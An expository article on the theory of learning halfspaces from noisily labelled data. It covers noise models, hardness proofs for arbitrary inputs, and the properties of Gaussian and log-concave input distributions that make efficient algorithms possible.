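# Why uniform, Gaussian and log-concave inputs make learning from corrupted data tractable

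## The problem: halfspaces, kinds of noise and kinds of guarantee

A halfspace is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes along a flat boundary, which in the plane is a straight line. The input x is a list of d numbers, and the rule has a matching list of weights w. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold t. The label is the sign of the result, w·x − t, either +1 or −1. If t = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous. A halfspace with any threshold is called affine. Halfspaces are among the oldest tools of machine learning. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) traces them from the perceptron of the 1950s to support vector machines.

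A learner receives examples drawn independently from some distribution. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, and the distribution of the inputs alone is called the marginal. The error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, and opt is the lowest error that any halfspace achieves. If opt is zero, some halfspace fits every example, and linear programming finds a good one quickly whatever the marginal. When some examples are corrupted, the difficulty of learning depends heavily on how they were corrupted.

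### Five kinds of noise on ten points

Suppose the true rule, the target, labels a point of the plane by the sign of its first coordinate, and the sample consists of these ten points:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| x₂ | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
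| label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |

The averaging rule, a simple learner, adds up y·x over the sample and uses the total as its weight vector w. On the clean data it gets w = (9.1, 1.3), which labels all ten points correctly. Now suppose the noise rate η is 20%, or about two examples in ten.

The mildest model is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with probability η and no adversary chooses which ones. If the labels of C and I flip, the averaging rule gets (4.7, −0.5) and still agrees with the target on all ten points. The rule tolerates this noise because the expected label at every input shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η, which shortens the rule's expected vector without changing its direction. Polynomial-time algorithms for this model have existed since the 1990s, as *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) recounts.

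Under Massart noise, an adversary picks a flip probability η(x) for each input x, anywhere between 0 and a bound η below 1/2, and the learner does not know the choice. For example, the adversary might set the probability to 20% at A, B and F, which are close to the boundary, and to zero elsewhere. In about half of all such samples, no label flips. Massart noise is harder to handle than random flips at the fixed rate η, even though the adversary can only make labels cleaner, because the signal now shrinks by a different factor, 1 − 2η(x), at each input, and the learner can no longer undo the damage by rescaling. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) credits the model to Massart and Nédélec's work of 2006.

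Under agnostic noise, also called adversarial label noise, an adversary chooses which labels to flip instead of tossing coins. It may relabel any region with probability at most η. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) specify that the adversary fixes the joint distribution of inputs and labels before any example appears, and that it must leave the marginal distribution of inputs unchanged. Here it might make the strip between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.6 negative, which flips the labels of A and B. The line x₁ = 0.6 then separates the two classes perfectly, and the learner cannot detect the change from the data.

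This line makes no mistakes on the corrupted labels and two on the original ones, so whether a learner that outputs it has succeeded depends on which labels we use to measure error. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that both conventions are in use. Agnostic learning usually measures error on the corrupted labels, and opt refers to those labels too. Opt never exceeds η, because the original target errs only on examples the adversary corrupted.

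The agnostic model need not involve an adversary. It grew out of a statistical framework that Haussler published in 1992. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie added the question of computing time in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They chose the name because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. On that reading, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner looks for the halfspace that fits them best.

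Malicious noise can corrupt the inputs as well as the labels. With probability η, independently for each example, the adversary may replace the example with any input and any label. It knows the target, the marginal, the examples so far and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and it has unlimited computing power. It cannot choose which examples it may replace or see future draws. Suppose it may replace D and H, and it puts a negative example at (50, 0) in place of each. The averaging rule then gives (−93.1, 1.8) and mislabels all ten of the original points. Label flips do much less damage. Flipping E and J, the two points farthest from the boundary, gives (1.7, 0.9), which mislabels only B and F. A learner who knew that the inputs were Gaussian would discard a point at 50, so knowing the marginal can limit the damage from malicious noise. Valiant (1985) introduced malicious errors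 in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, and Kearns and Li worked out the general theory in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) describes a stronger adversary, which looks at the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. Only the number of replacements is random, with an average of η times the sample size. On the ten points, this adversary would replace A and B with negative examples at (0.7, 1.0) and (0.7, −0.8), so that the line x₁ = 0.8 fits every point. A malicious adversary could insert the same two points, but the coins select both A and B only one time in 25, so the sample would usually still contain evidence against that line. A close variant of nasty noise, bounded contamination, caps the number of replacements at η times the sample size. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic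 Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) treats the two models together.

How much harder nasty noise is than malicious noise depends on whether the learner must work for every marginal. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that when the learner must work for every marginal, an efficient learner for malicious noise yields one for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with somewhat larger error. For a fixed marginal, they showed that the gap between the tolerable rates can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert). They constructed classes specifically to show this gap, and these do not include halfspaces. Even so, a theorem about malicious noise under Gaussian inputs can't be assumed to hold for nasty noise without checking the proof.

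### What counts as success

Guarantees for agnostic noise come in three main forms. The strongest is error at most opt + ε, where the learner chooses ε and pays for a small one with more examples and more time. A slightly weaker form is (1+μ)opt + ε for a small constant μ, and a weaker one again is C·opt + ε for some fixed constant C. All of them hold with high probability over the draw of the sample. With ε = 1% they come to this:

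| Guarantee | opt = 1% | opt = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| opt + ε | 2% | 21% |
| (1+μ)opt + ε, with μ = 0.1 | 2.1% | 23% |
| C·opt + ε, with C = 5 | 6% | 101% |

All three guarantees are useful when the data are nearly clean. But when opt = 20%, a constant-factor guarantee with C ≥ 2.5 only bounds the error by 50% or more, which is no better than a coin toss. The size of C therefore matters when the data are noisy, yet theorems often don't specify it. For example, the main theorem in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) shows only that a universal constant exists.

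Some guarantees bound the error by a root of opt. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, obtain error of order opt^(1/c) + ε with c = 25, and say a better value may be possible. Ignoring the other constants, an opt of 1% gives a bound of about 83%, and opt has to be below about three in a hundred million for the bound to beat random guessing. The theorem matters because it gives the first polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for the cube, but the bound is too loose to predict the error on a real data set.

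Results on malicious and nasty noise often give the noise rate η that a learner tolerates while keeping its error below ε, instead of bounding the error in terms of η. Tolerating η = Ω(ε), a rate of at least some constant times ε, is equivalent to having error at most a constant times η. If the constant in the tolerated rate is 1/5, for example, the error is at most 5η. For these two models, error is always measured against the clean target, because the learner isn't meant to predict the adversary's insertions.

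A proper learner must output a halfspace, while an improper learner may output any classifier that is quick to evaluate, such as the sign of a polynomial, as long as its error compares well with that of the best halfspace. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie adopted this distinction from late-1980s work on noise-free learning. In their agnostic model, the learner is judged against the best rule in a "touchstone" class but may choose its output from a different class. Enlarging the output class can make an intractable problem tractable, so a hardness proof for proper learners does not rule out success by an improper one. A proper algorithm, where one exists, still has the advantage of giving the user a classifier that is simpler to store and inspect.

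### A ceiling that no algorithm escapes

Kearns and Li proved that under malicious noise a learner can guarantee error ε only if η is below ε/(1+ε). For 10% error the noise rate has to be under 9.1%. The argument makes two different targets produce identical data. Suppose two halfspaces disagree at a single input u, which has probability ε, and agree on every other input that occurs. If the first is the target, clean examples show u with a plus at rate (1−η)ε. The adversary uses all its turns to show u with a minus, at rate η. If the second halfspace is the target, it swaps the signs. When η = (1−η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1+ε), the input u turns up equally often with either label under both targets, and the learner has nothing to go on. Whichever label it settles on for u, its error is ε under one of the two targets. An adversary with a higher noise rate can use up the surplus by behaving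 honestly. (Kearns and Li's own proof needs four points, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately.)

The argument uses a single input that carries all of the disputed probability, which a continuous distribution does not have. Awasthi and colleagues remark that a slight variant of the construction gives the same ceiling even for a continuous uniform distribution, but Blanc's theorem shows that this is too pessimistic by a factor of about two. A randomized classifier can reduce its error to essentially ½·η/(1−η). Where no single input is heavy, a deterministic classifier can match it by, in effect, giving half of the disputed region one label and half the other. For 10% error, the tolerable noise rate rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. This rate is still proportional to ε, which is why η = Ω(ε) counts as optimal up to the constant.

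For nasty noise, the corresponding limit on deterministic classifiers is an error of 2η. Klivans and colleagues explain the factor of 2. The halfspace with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample misclassifies at most an η fraction of it, but those mistakes may all be on genuine examples, and the halfspace may also misclassify every example the adversary removed.

### Running time is the obstacle

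The obstacle is computation time, not a shortage of examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues recall the standard fact that a learner with unlimited time can bring its error down to a constant times η, under both malicious and nasty noise, by searching for the rule in the class that agrees with the most examples. For halfspaces, the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the dimension d, but the search is too slow. A hyperplane can split a thousand points in general position in 50 dimensions in about 10⁸⁵ ways, too many to check one by one. No efficient algorithm is likely to work on every data set either, because finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard.

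"Efficient" therefore means a running time polynomial in d. In practice, the dependence on 1/ε also matters a lot. A running time of d^(1/ε²) is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but at ε = 10% it is d^100. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε is called fully polynomial.

### Four input distributions

Worst-case data sets may not resemble anything a reasonable source of inputs would produce. The positive results therefore restrict the marginal distribution of the inputs, and four restrictions are common.

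Under the uniform distribution on the cube, each of the d coordinates is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under the uniform distribution on the sphere, x is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and every direction is equally likely. Under the standard Gaussian, the d coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The last two are closely related because dividing a Gaussian vector by its length gives a uniform point on the sphere, and a homogeneous halfspace gives both the same label.

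An isotropic log-concave distribution has mean zero, identity covariance, and a density whose logarithm is concave. Examples include the standard Gaussian and, after suitable shifting and scaling, the uniform distribution over any convex body. Log-concavity rules out heavy tails and well-separated clusters. Isotropy is less restrictive because a learner can estimate the mean and covariance and then change coordinates, as Zheng's algorithm does without knowing either in advance.

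Unlike the other input distributions, the uniform distribution on the cube is discrete, so a single hyperplane can contain a large share of the probability. For example, half of the cube's points satisfy x₁ = x₂. Chandrasekaran and colleagues identify this as the reason the fast algorithms for continuous inputs do not carry over to the cube.

When the marginal is arbitrary and the label noise adversarial, nobody knows an efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee, and researchers believe that none exists even when opt is very small. If the marginal is instead isotropic log-concave, Awasthi and colleagues reach error O(opt) + ε in fully polynomial time for homogeneous halfspaces, and Zheng extended this to affine halfspaces in November 2026. Kalai and colleagues reach opt + ε on all four kinds of input, in time polynomial in d for each fixed ε but with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks.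 For Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms can achieve an intermediate guarantee of (1+μ)opt + ε. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) cites hardness results indicating that fully polynomial algorithms probably cannot improve on a constant factor, even for Gaussian inputs. On the cube, fully polynomial algorithms have so far reached only the 25th root of opt.

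## What cannot be done when the inputs are arbitrary

Repeated sampling extends linear programming from noise-free to slightly noisy data. The learner draws a batch whose size is a few times d and looks for a halfspace that fits every example in it. If none exists, it draws a new batch. When opt is about (log d)/d, a batch contains no errors with probability at least one over some power of d, so polynomially many attempts suffice. In 1,000 dimensions, the method works for opt up to about 0.7%. According to Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, the best known efficient algorithms for arbitrary inputs tolerate hardly more noise than this. Above that level, they guarantee nothing better than 50% error, which the learner can achieve with any hyperplane by choosing the better of its two labelings.

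### If the output must be a halfspace

Suppose someone hands over a list of labelled points with a promise that one of these statements is true:

- some halfspace labels at least 99% of the points correctly;
- no halfspace labels more than 51% of them correctly.

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, and remains so for any constants below 100% and above 50%. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same result. Their proof also works for points on the cube, whereas the 2006 proof needs real-valued coordinates (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010, *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*).

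A proper learner with even a weak guarantee could be used to distinguish the two cases. One can train it on random draws from the list and count the points its halfspace labels correctly. If the learner guarantees an error below 49% whenever opt is at most 1%, its halfspace labels more than 51% of the points correctly in the 99% case, which no halfspace can do in the other case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time proper learner can have such a guarantee.

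The 2006 proof by Feldman's group starts from vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding a smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. They take graphs with five edges at each vertex and assign an unknown xᵢ to each vertex i. They then write the equation xᵢ = 0 for each vertex and three equations for each edge between i and j: xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, xᵢ = 1 and xⱼ = 1. At most two of these three can hold together. Setting the unknowns to 1 on a cover and to 0 elsewhere satisfies two equations for every edge and one for every vertex outside the cover, so a smaller cover satisfies more equations.

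The gap is still narrow at this stage, since some assignment may satisfy up to 65% of the equations in the bad systems. Two operations together widen it. Tensoring multiplies the equations in pairs and renames each product xᵢxⱼ as a new unknown, so that the system stays linear. Since a product is zero if either factor is, a new equation fails only when both originals do. This squares the share of failed equations, for example from 35% to 12%, but it also makes the bad systems easier to satisfy. Boosting counters this by replacing groups of equations with many combinations of their members, so that a single failure in a group makes nearly all of its combinations fail. Alternating the two operations produces systems in which either almost all of the equations can hold or almost none can.

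The 50% comes from the last step, which turns each equation a(x) = 0 into two inequalities, a(x) < τ and a(x) > −τ for a small tolerance τ, and each inequality into a labelled point. An assignment that solves the equation satisfies both inequalities, and one that misses by more than τ satisfies exactly one. If at most 2% of the equations can hold together, a halfspace gets both points right for at most 2% of the pairs and one point right for the rest, so it labels at most 51% of the points correctly.

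The task can stay hard even when the rule behind the clean examples is very simple. Feldman and colleagues showed in 2010 that finding a halfspace with 51% accuracy is NP-hard even when a conjunction, such as "x₂ and x₅ are true and x₉ is false", fits 99% of the examples. Every conjunction is a halfspace, so some halfspace also fits 99% of them. The theorem applies to any method that outputs halfspaces, including the perceptron and linear support vector machines.

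Letting the learner output a slightly richer function doesn't help either. A polynomial threshold function labels x by the sign of a polynomial p(x), and a halfspace is the degree-1 case. The agnostic learner of Kalai and colleagues outputs such functions, so in 2006 it was natural to ask whether low-degree polynomials could also work on arbitrary inputs, where learning halfspaces is hard. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) shows that, for every constant degree, finding a polynomial threshold function with 51% accuracy is NP-hard even when a halfspace fits 99% of the points.

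### If the learner may output anything

These proofs do not extend to improper learners. In the 51% case, some classifier other than a halfspace may still fit the points well, so an improper learner's success would not reveal which case holds. No NP-hardness proof is known for improper learning, and *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) cites evidence that the obstacle may be inherent. Hardness results for improper learners instead assume that some other problem is hard, usually one from cryptography or about random formulas.

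For years this approach gave only weak results. Feldman and colleagues used the security of a lattice-based encryption scheme in 2006 to rule out improper learners, but only when the noise rate is extremely close to 50%. Other proofs ruled out error opt + ε and left open the possibility of 1.001 times opt. Daniely closed that gap, and Tiegel later reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption:

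| | Value of opt | Error that no polynomial-time learner can reach | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely | any constant above 0 | 1/2 − 1/d^c, for any constant c | random XOR formulas are hard to tell from nearly satisfiable ones |
| Daniely, stronger version | 2^(−(log d)^(1−ν)), for any small ν | the same | the same, with longer constraints |
| Tiegel | exp(−(log d)^(1−c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1 | 1/2 − γ, with γ smaller than 1 over any polynomial in d | worst-case lattice problems are hard |

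In the last two rows, opt shrinks faster than any power of 1/log d but more slowly than any power of 1/d, so it comes fairly close to the (log d)/d at which the batch trick works. Either theorem rules out a constant-factor guarantee for arbitrary inputs, since C·opt would be far below 1/2.

Daniely's hard inputs lie on the cube, where efficient learning is possible if the inputs are uniformly distributed. Restricting inputs to the cube therefore does not help unless their distribution is also restricted. The theorem still holds with a margin, meaning that nearly all examples lie at least a certain distance from the boundary. For statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, Daniely proves a comparable bound without any assumption.

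There is also older, indirect evidence of hardness. A halfspace learner that achieved accuracy usefully above 50% on nearly clean data would yield a quasi-polynomial algorithm for learning constant-depth circuits, and finding such an algorithm is a long-standing open problem.

The hardness carries over to stronger adversaries. A nasty adversary can replace an example with the same input and the opposite label, so a nasty-noise learner with small error would also tolerate label flips. For arbitrary marginals, Blanc, Huang and colleagues' conversion turns a malicious-noise learner into a nasty-noise learner, so an efficient malicious-noise learner with small error is just as unlikely.

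### Turning a polynomial into a halfspace

Both improper proofs use the same device. Take the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) with label + and the points (2, −1) and (−2, 1) with label −. No line separates them, because the midpoint of the positive pair and the midpoint of the negative pair are both the origin. The degree-2 polynomial x₁x₂, however, has the right sign at all four points. Now replace each point with the list of its monomials, meaning all products of its coordinates up to degree 2:

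| Point | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | + |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | + |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | − |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | − |

In the new five-dimensional space, the weights (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) with threshold 0 define a halfspace that classifies every point correctly. Any other quadratic rule also becomes a halfspace in this space. For example, the rule that labels points + outside the circle x₁² + x₂² = 3 becomes the halfspace with weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and threshold 3.

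There are at most about n^k monomials of degree up to k in n variables. Lifting the input x, which means replacing it with the list of these monomials' values, turns every degree-k polynomial threshold function into a halfspace with the same error. The lift adds no information, and it removes none because the list includes the original coordinates. If no fast algorithm can predict the label from x, none can predict it from the list either.

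The lift gives the learner more time, because time polynomial in d is now time polynomial in n^k, which can be far larger than n. A hardness proof therefore has to start from a problem in n variables that is hard even for algorithms that run this long.

### Daniely's proof from random XOR formulas

An XOR formula is a set of constraints on n unknown signs, each +1 or −1. Each constraint requires the product of K of the unknowns to have a given sign. If the constraints are random, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. The task is to distinguish such a formula from one in which some assignment satisfies, for example, 99% of the constraints. If an assignment satisfies all of them, Gaussian elimination finds it, but if even the best assignment violates 1%, the best algorithms that Daniely cites need about n^(K/2) constraints.

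Daniely treats each constraint as an input and an assignment of the unknowns as the classifier. To get both labels, the reduction leaves half of the constraints unchanged and labels them +1. In each of the others, it negates one unknown and labels the result −1. An assignment that satisfies 99% of the original constraints still labels 99% of the examples correctly. If the formula was random, the labels are independent coin tosses.

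No efficient learner can fit a large enough sample whose labels are coin tosses, whatever form its output takes. A learner that uses r random bits in total, including those that choose its examples, can output at most 2^r different classifiers. If the sample is much larger than r, it is very unlikely that any of these classifiers labels noticeably more than half of it correctly. A learner that finds such a classifier is therefore strong evidence that the formula was not random.

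The reduction also needs a halfspace that fits the examples when the formula is nearly satisfiable. A product of K signs is a polynomial of degree K, but lifting to that degree would give the learner enough time to solve the XOR problem outright. A lower degree works because the product depends only on the sum of the signs, which is usually small. With K = 100, the sum lies between −22 and 22 about 98% of the time. It is always even, so it can take only 23 values in that range, and a polynomial of degree 22 can match the product at all of them. In general, degree ½√K·log K is enough. Because the sums might behave differently in a formula that isn't random, the reduction first checks that small groups of unknowns occur about as often as they would in a random one. If the check fails, the reduction can conclude that the formula is not random without running the learner.

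The lower degree keeps the lifted dimension d small enough for the proof to work. d is at most about n^(√K·log K), while a simplified version of the theorem assumes hardness for formulas with n^(K/4) constraints. Such a formula gives at least about d^(√K/(4 log K)) examples, and the exponent grows without limit with K. So for any polynomial bound on the learner's running time, some K makes the formula large enough. This version gives an opt of 2%. To lower opt further, Daniely replaces single constraints with majority votes over several of them.

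### Tiegel's proof from lattice problems

Daniely has to assume that random formulas are hard, whereas Tiegel starts from two lattice problems whose worst cases are believed to be hard. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n basis vectors. In Tiegel's rough description, one problem asks whether a lattice contains a short non-zero vector, and the other asks for a basis made of short vectors. Both require only approximate answers, within a factor polynomial in n.

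Learning with errors (LWE), a problem introduced by Regev, connects lattices to learning. A secret vector s holds n integers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number b = a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), the vector a = (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes it 14. The solver is given only (4, 7) and 14. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would again make it easy to recover s from many such samples. In another version of the problem, the solver only has to distinguish these samples from pairs in which b is random.

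Tiegel uses a continuous version of LWE (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The secret is a random unit vector w in n dimensions. Each sample is a Gaussian vector y together with z = γ(w·y) + e modulo 1, where γ is at least 2√n and e is a very small Gaussian error. The task is to distinguish these samples from pairs where z is uniform and independent of y. Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for this task would give a fast quantum algorithm for every instance of the lattice problems. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later derived hardness from ordinary LWE for some parameters, which removes the need for a quantum algorithm.

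The reduction to halfspaces then runs as follows.

1. *Labels.* For each example, toss a coin. On heads, wait for a sample with z close to 0, keep its y and label it +. On tails, wait for a sample with z close to 1/2 and label it −.

2. *Layers.* Since z goes through a full cycle whenever w·y grows by 1/γ, the positive examples lie in thin parallel layers at distance 1/γ from each other, and the negative examples lie in layers halfway between them. With n = 100 and γ = 20, the positive layers are 0.05 apart. Cutting off the negligible tails makes the layers disjoint.

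3. *Unpredictability.* If z was unrelated to y, the procedure in step 1 produces Gaussian inputs with coin-toss labels, which nobody can predict. So train any learner on half of the examples and test its classifier on the rest. An error noticeably below 50% shows that the samples came from CLWE. A fast learner would therefore solve CLWE.

4. *A polynomial that fits.* Someone who knows w can label the examples with a polynomial in w·y that is negative on the 2ℓ most central negative layers and positive on all other layers. It changes sign on either side of each of these negative layers, so its degree is 4ℓ. Its only mistakes are on negative examples further out. With n = 100 and ℓ = 60, those are more than about three standard deviations from the centre, and the error is about 0.14%.

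5. *The lift.* Replacing each y with its monomials of degree up to 4ℓ turns the polynomial into a halfspace in d ≈ n^(4ℓ) dimensions. It has the same tiny error, so opt is tiny too, but the labels are as hard to predict as before.

The parameter ℓ must satisfy two conditions. Opt is roughly exp(−ℓ²/γ²), so ℓ must be much larger than √n. But the learner may use time polynomial in n^(4ℓ), which must stay below the time CLWE is assumed to require. Tiegel assumes that no algorithm solves CLWE in time 2^(n^δ) for any δ below 1, which is a stronger assumption than ruling out polynomial-time algorithms. Under this assumption, ℓ = n^0.9, for example, meets both conditions when n is large.

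The theorem is asymptotic. At n = 100 and ℓ = 60, the lift produces about 10⁸⁸ monomials, far more than 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰, so the reduction proves nothing at that size. With the same three standard deviations, the number of monomials drops below 2^n only when n is in the thousands, and d then has thousands of binary digits. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every distribution in every dimension, but it does not show that a particular data set with 1,000 features is hard.

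In this construction, every input has a fixed label, so the best halfspace is either always right or always wrong about it. Massart noise keeps the flip probability below 1/2 at every input, which rules out inputs where the best halfspace is always wrong, so hardness in that model needs a separate proof.

### Why the proof fails for Gaussian inputs

In the five-dimensional example, the first two coordinates determine the other three. The third, for instance, is always the square of the first. The inputs therefore lie on a curved two-dimensional surface. The gap between the number of coordinates and the number of free variables is far larger in Tiegel's construction, where only about (log d)^(1+c) variables determine all d coordinates.

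A vector drawn from a Gaussian or any other full-dimensional log-concave distribution in d dimensions lies on such a surface with probability zero. The uniform distribution on the cube also excludes Daniely's inputs, because its coordinates are independent and so none can be the product of two others.

The lift is therefore the step that fails under a Gaussian marginal. Tiegel remarks that it is unclear what distribution one could start from to get a Gaussian after lifting. No distribution works for the current list of monomials, because it includes x₁², which is never negative, while a Gaussian coordinate is negative half the time. The layers are compatible with a Gaussian marginal. If the reduction keeps every sample and labels it by whether z is below 1/2, the inputs are exactly Gaussian and the labels are still hard to predict. But without the lift, a halfspace can make only one cut through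 the many alternating layers, so it mislabels nearly half of the examples. Opt is then close to 1/2, so the argument no longer applies to nearly clean data, although it still gives a lower bound on the time needed to reach opt + ε.

Weaker conditions on the inputs would not exclude the hard examples. A linear change of coordinates gives the lifted inputs mean zero and identity covariance and maps halfspaces to halfspaces, so the problem is exactly as hard for isotropic inputs. Requiring a density does not help either, because the reduction could add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to every lifted input, which would give the inputs a density and leave almost all labels correct. Requiring the inputs to be both isotropic and log-concave does exclude the hard examples, because an isotropic log-concave density cannot exceed a limit that depends only on d, so a thin enough shell around the surface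 contains almost none of its probability.

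## The properties of the input distribution that the algorithms use

The algorithms for Gaussian, uniform and log-concave inputs rely on six properties of those distributions. A theorem also covers any other input distribution that has the properties its proof uses. In this section, halfspaces are homogeneous and weight vectors have length 1, except where a threshold is mentioned.

### Projections onto a line or a plane

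A halfspace's label depends on x only through w·x, the projection of x onto a line. Comparing two halfspaces with weight vectors u and v requires only u·x and v·x, which are determined by the projection of x onto the plane containing u and v. If all these projections are well behaved with the same constants, the bounds don't depend on d, the dimension of x.

Projections of a log-concave distribution are also log-concave. Suppose the inputs are uniform over a convex region of the plane whose vertical slices at x = 0 and x = 2 have lengths 2 and 4. By convexity, the slice at x = 1 contains the midpoint of any segment joining the other two slices, so its length is at least 3. When the inputs are projected onto the x-axis, their density is proportional to the slice length. Log-concavity requires the slice at x = 1 to have length at least √(2·4) ≈ 2.83, so a length of 3 or more satisfies it. The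 Prékopa–Leindler inequality extends this argument to every log-concave density and any number of dimensions.

Log-concavity restricts the shape of a distribution, while isotropy fixes its position and scale. A Gaussian in the plane with standard deviation 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other is log-concave, but turning a weight vector by 0.1 radians changes anywhere from 0.03% to 87% of the labels, depending on the vector's initial direction. If both standard deviations are 1, the share is always 3.2%.

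In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, Balcan and Long (2012) remove the isotropy assumption by whitening, which means multiplying x by Σ^(−1/2) and w by Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. This leaves w·x, and therefore every label, unchanged. If the mean is not zero, the learner also has to centre the data, which turns a homogeneous halfspace into an affine one.

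The uniform distribution on the sphere in d dimensions is not log-concave, because it has no density on the whole space. But its projections onto planes are log-concave when d is at least four, and they are isotropic if the sphere has radius √d. Arguments for isotropic log-concave inputs that use only the input's projections onto planes therefore also apply to the sphere.

### Slabs and tails

A slab of half-width b is the set of inputs with |w·x| ≤ b, where w is a unit vector. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, w·x is a standard normal variable with density about 0.4 near zero, so a thin slab has probability about 0.8b. With b = 0.1, it contains about 8% of the inputs.

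A similar statement holds for any isotropic log-concave distribution. Balcan and Long list the relevant facts, most of which they credit to Lovász and Vempala. The density of w·x is at most 1 everywhere, at least 1/8 at zero, and at least 1/16 within 1/9 of zero, so for b up to 1/9 the slab has probability between b/8 and 2b. The upper bound, known as anti-concentration, also holds for slabs that are not centred at the origin, which matters for affine halfspaces. The lower bound limits how many examples a learner must draw if it keeps only those in a narrow slab.

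Log-concavity also limits the tails. Once a concave function begins to fall, it keeps falling at least as steeply, so the logarithm of the density drops at least linearly and the density at least exponentially. The probability that |w·x| exceeds t is at most e^(1−t). For t = 10 this is 0.012%, whereas Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 1%. Gaussian tails are far lighter, of order e^(−t²/2), but not every log-concave distribution has tails that light. An exponential distribution shifted to mean zero is log-concave, and its tail decays only exponentially.

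These tail bounds concern linear functions of x. *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026) proves a much more general form of concentration, the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture. It implies that, for every isotropic log-concave distribution, the variance of a smooth function is at most a universal constant times its average squared gradient. The length of x has a gradient of size 1, so its variance stays bounded however large d is. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, the length is typically within a constant of 100. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) gives a shorter proof using Song and Zhang's main criterion. The six properties here do not depend on the KLS result.

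### Density near the centre of a plane

The next property is that every two-dimensional projection has a density above some fixed constant near the origin. For a Gaussian, the density at the origin is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. For isotropic log-concave inputs, a short argument gives a lower bound of about 0.01:

1. Let δ be the density at the origin. The points with density above δ form a convex set that does not contain the origin, so some line through the origin has all of them on one side.
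2. On the other side, the density is at most δ. That half-plane still has probability at least 1/e, or 37%, as does every half-plane whose edge passes through the mean of a log-concave distribution.
3. The two variances add up to 2, so at most 20% of the inputs lie farther than √10 from the origin.
4. At least 17% of the inputs therefore lie in a half-disc of area 5π ≈ 15.7 where the density is at most δ. So δ is at least 0.17/15.7 ≈ 0.01.

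Balcan and Long give a bound that holds throughout the disc of radius 1/9, though with a much smaller constant, 2^(−16).

Rotational symmetry alone would not be enough, because the uniform distribution on a circle in the plane centered at the origin is symmetric but has no inputs near the origin.

### Disagreement and angle

Learning algorithms control the angle θ between their weight vector u and the target's weight vector v, but a user cares about how often the two halfspaces disagree. In the plane that contains u and v, the halfspaces' boundaries are lines that cross at the origin at angle θ. The halfspaces disagree in two opposite wedges between these lines, each with opening angle θ. If the distribution is rotationally symmetric, every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the wedges have total probability 2θ/(2π) = θ/π. For example, the halfspaces disagree on 3.2% of inputs when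 the angle is 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). This probability depends only on the directions of the inputs, so the formula holds for any rotationally symmetric distribution with no probability at the origin, even one with very heavy tails.

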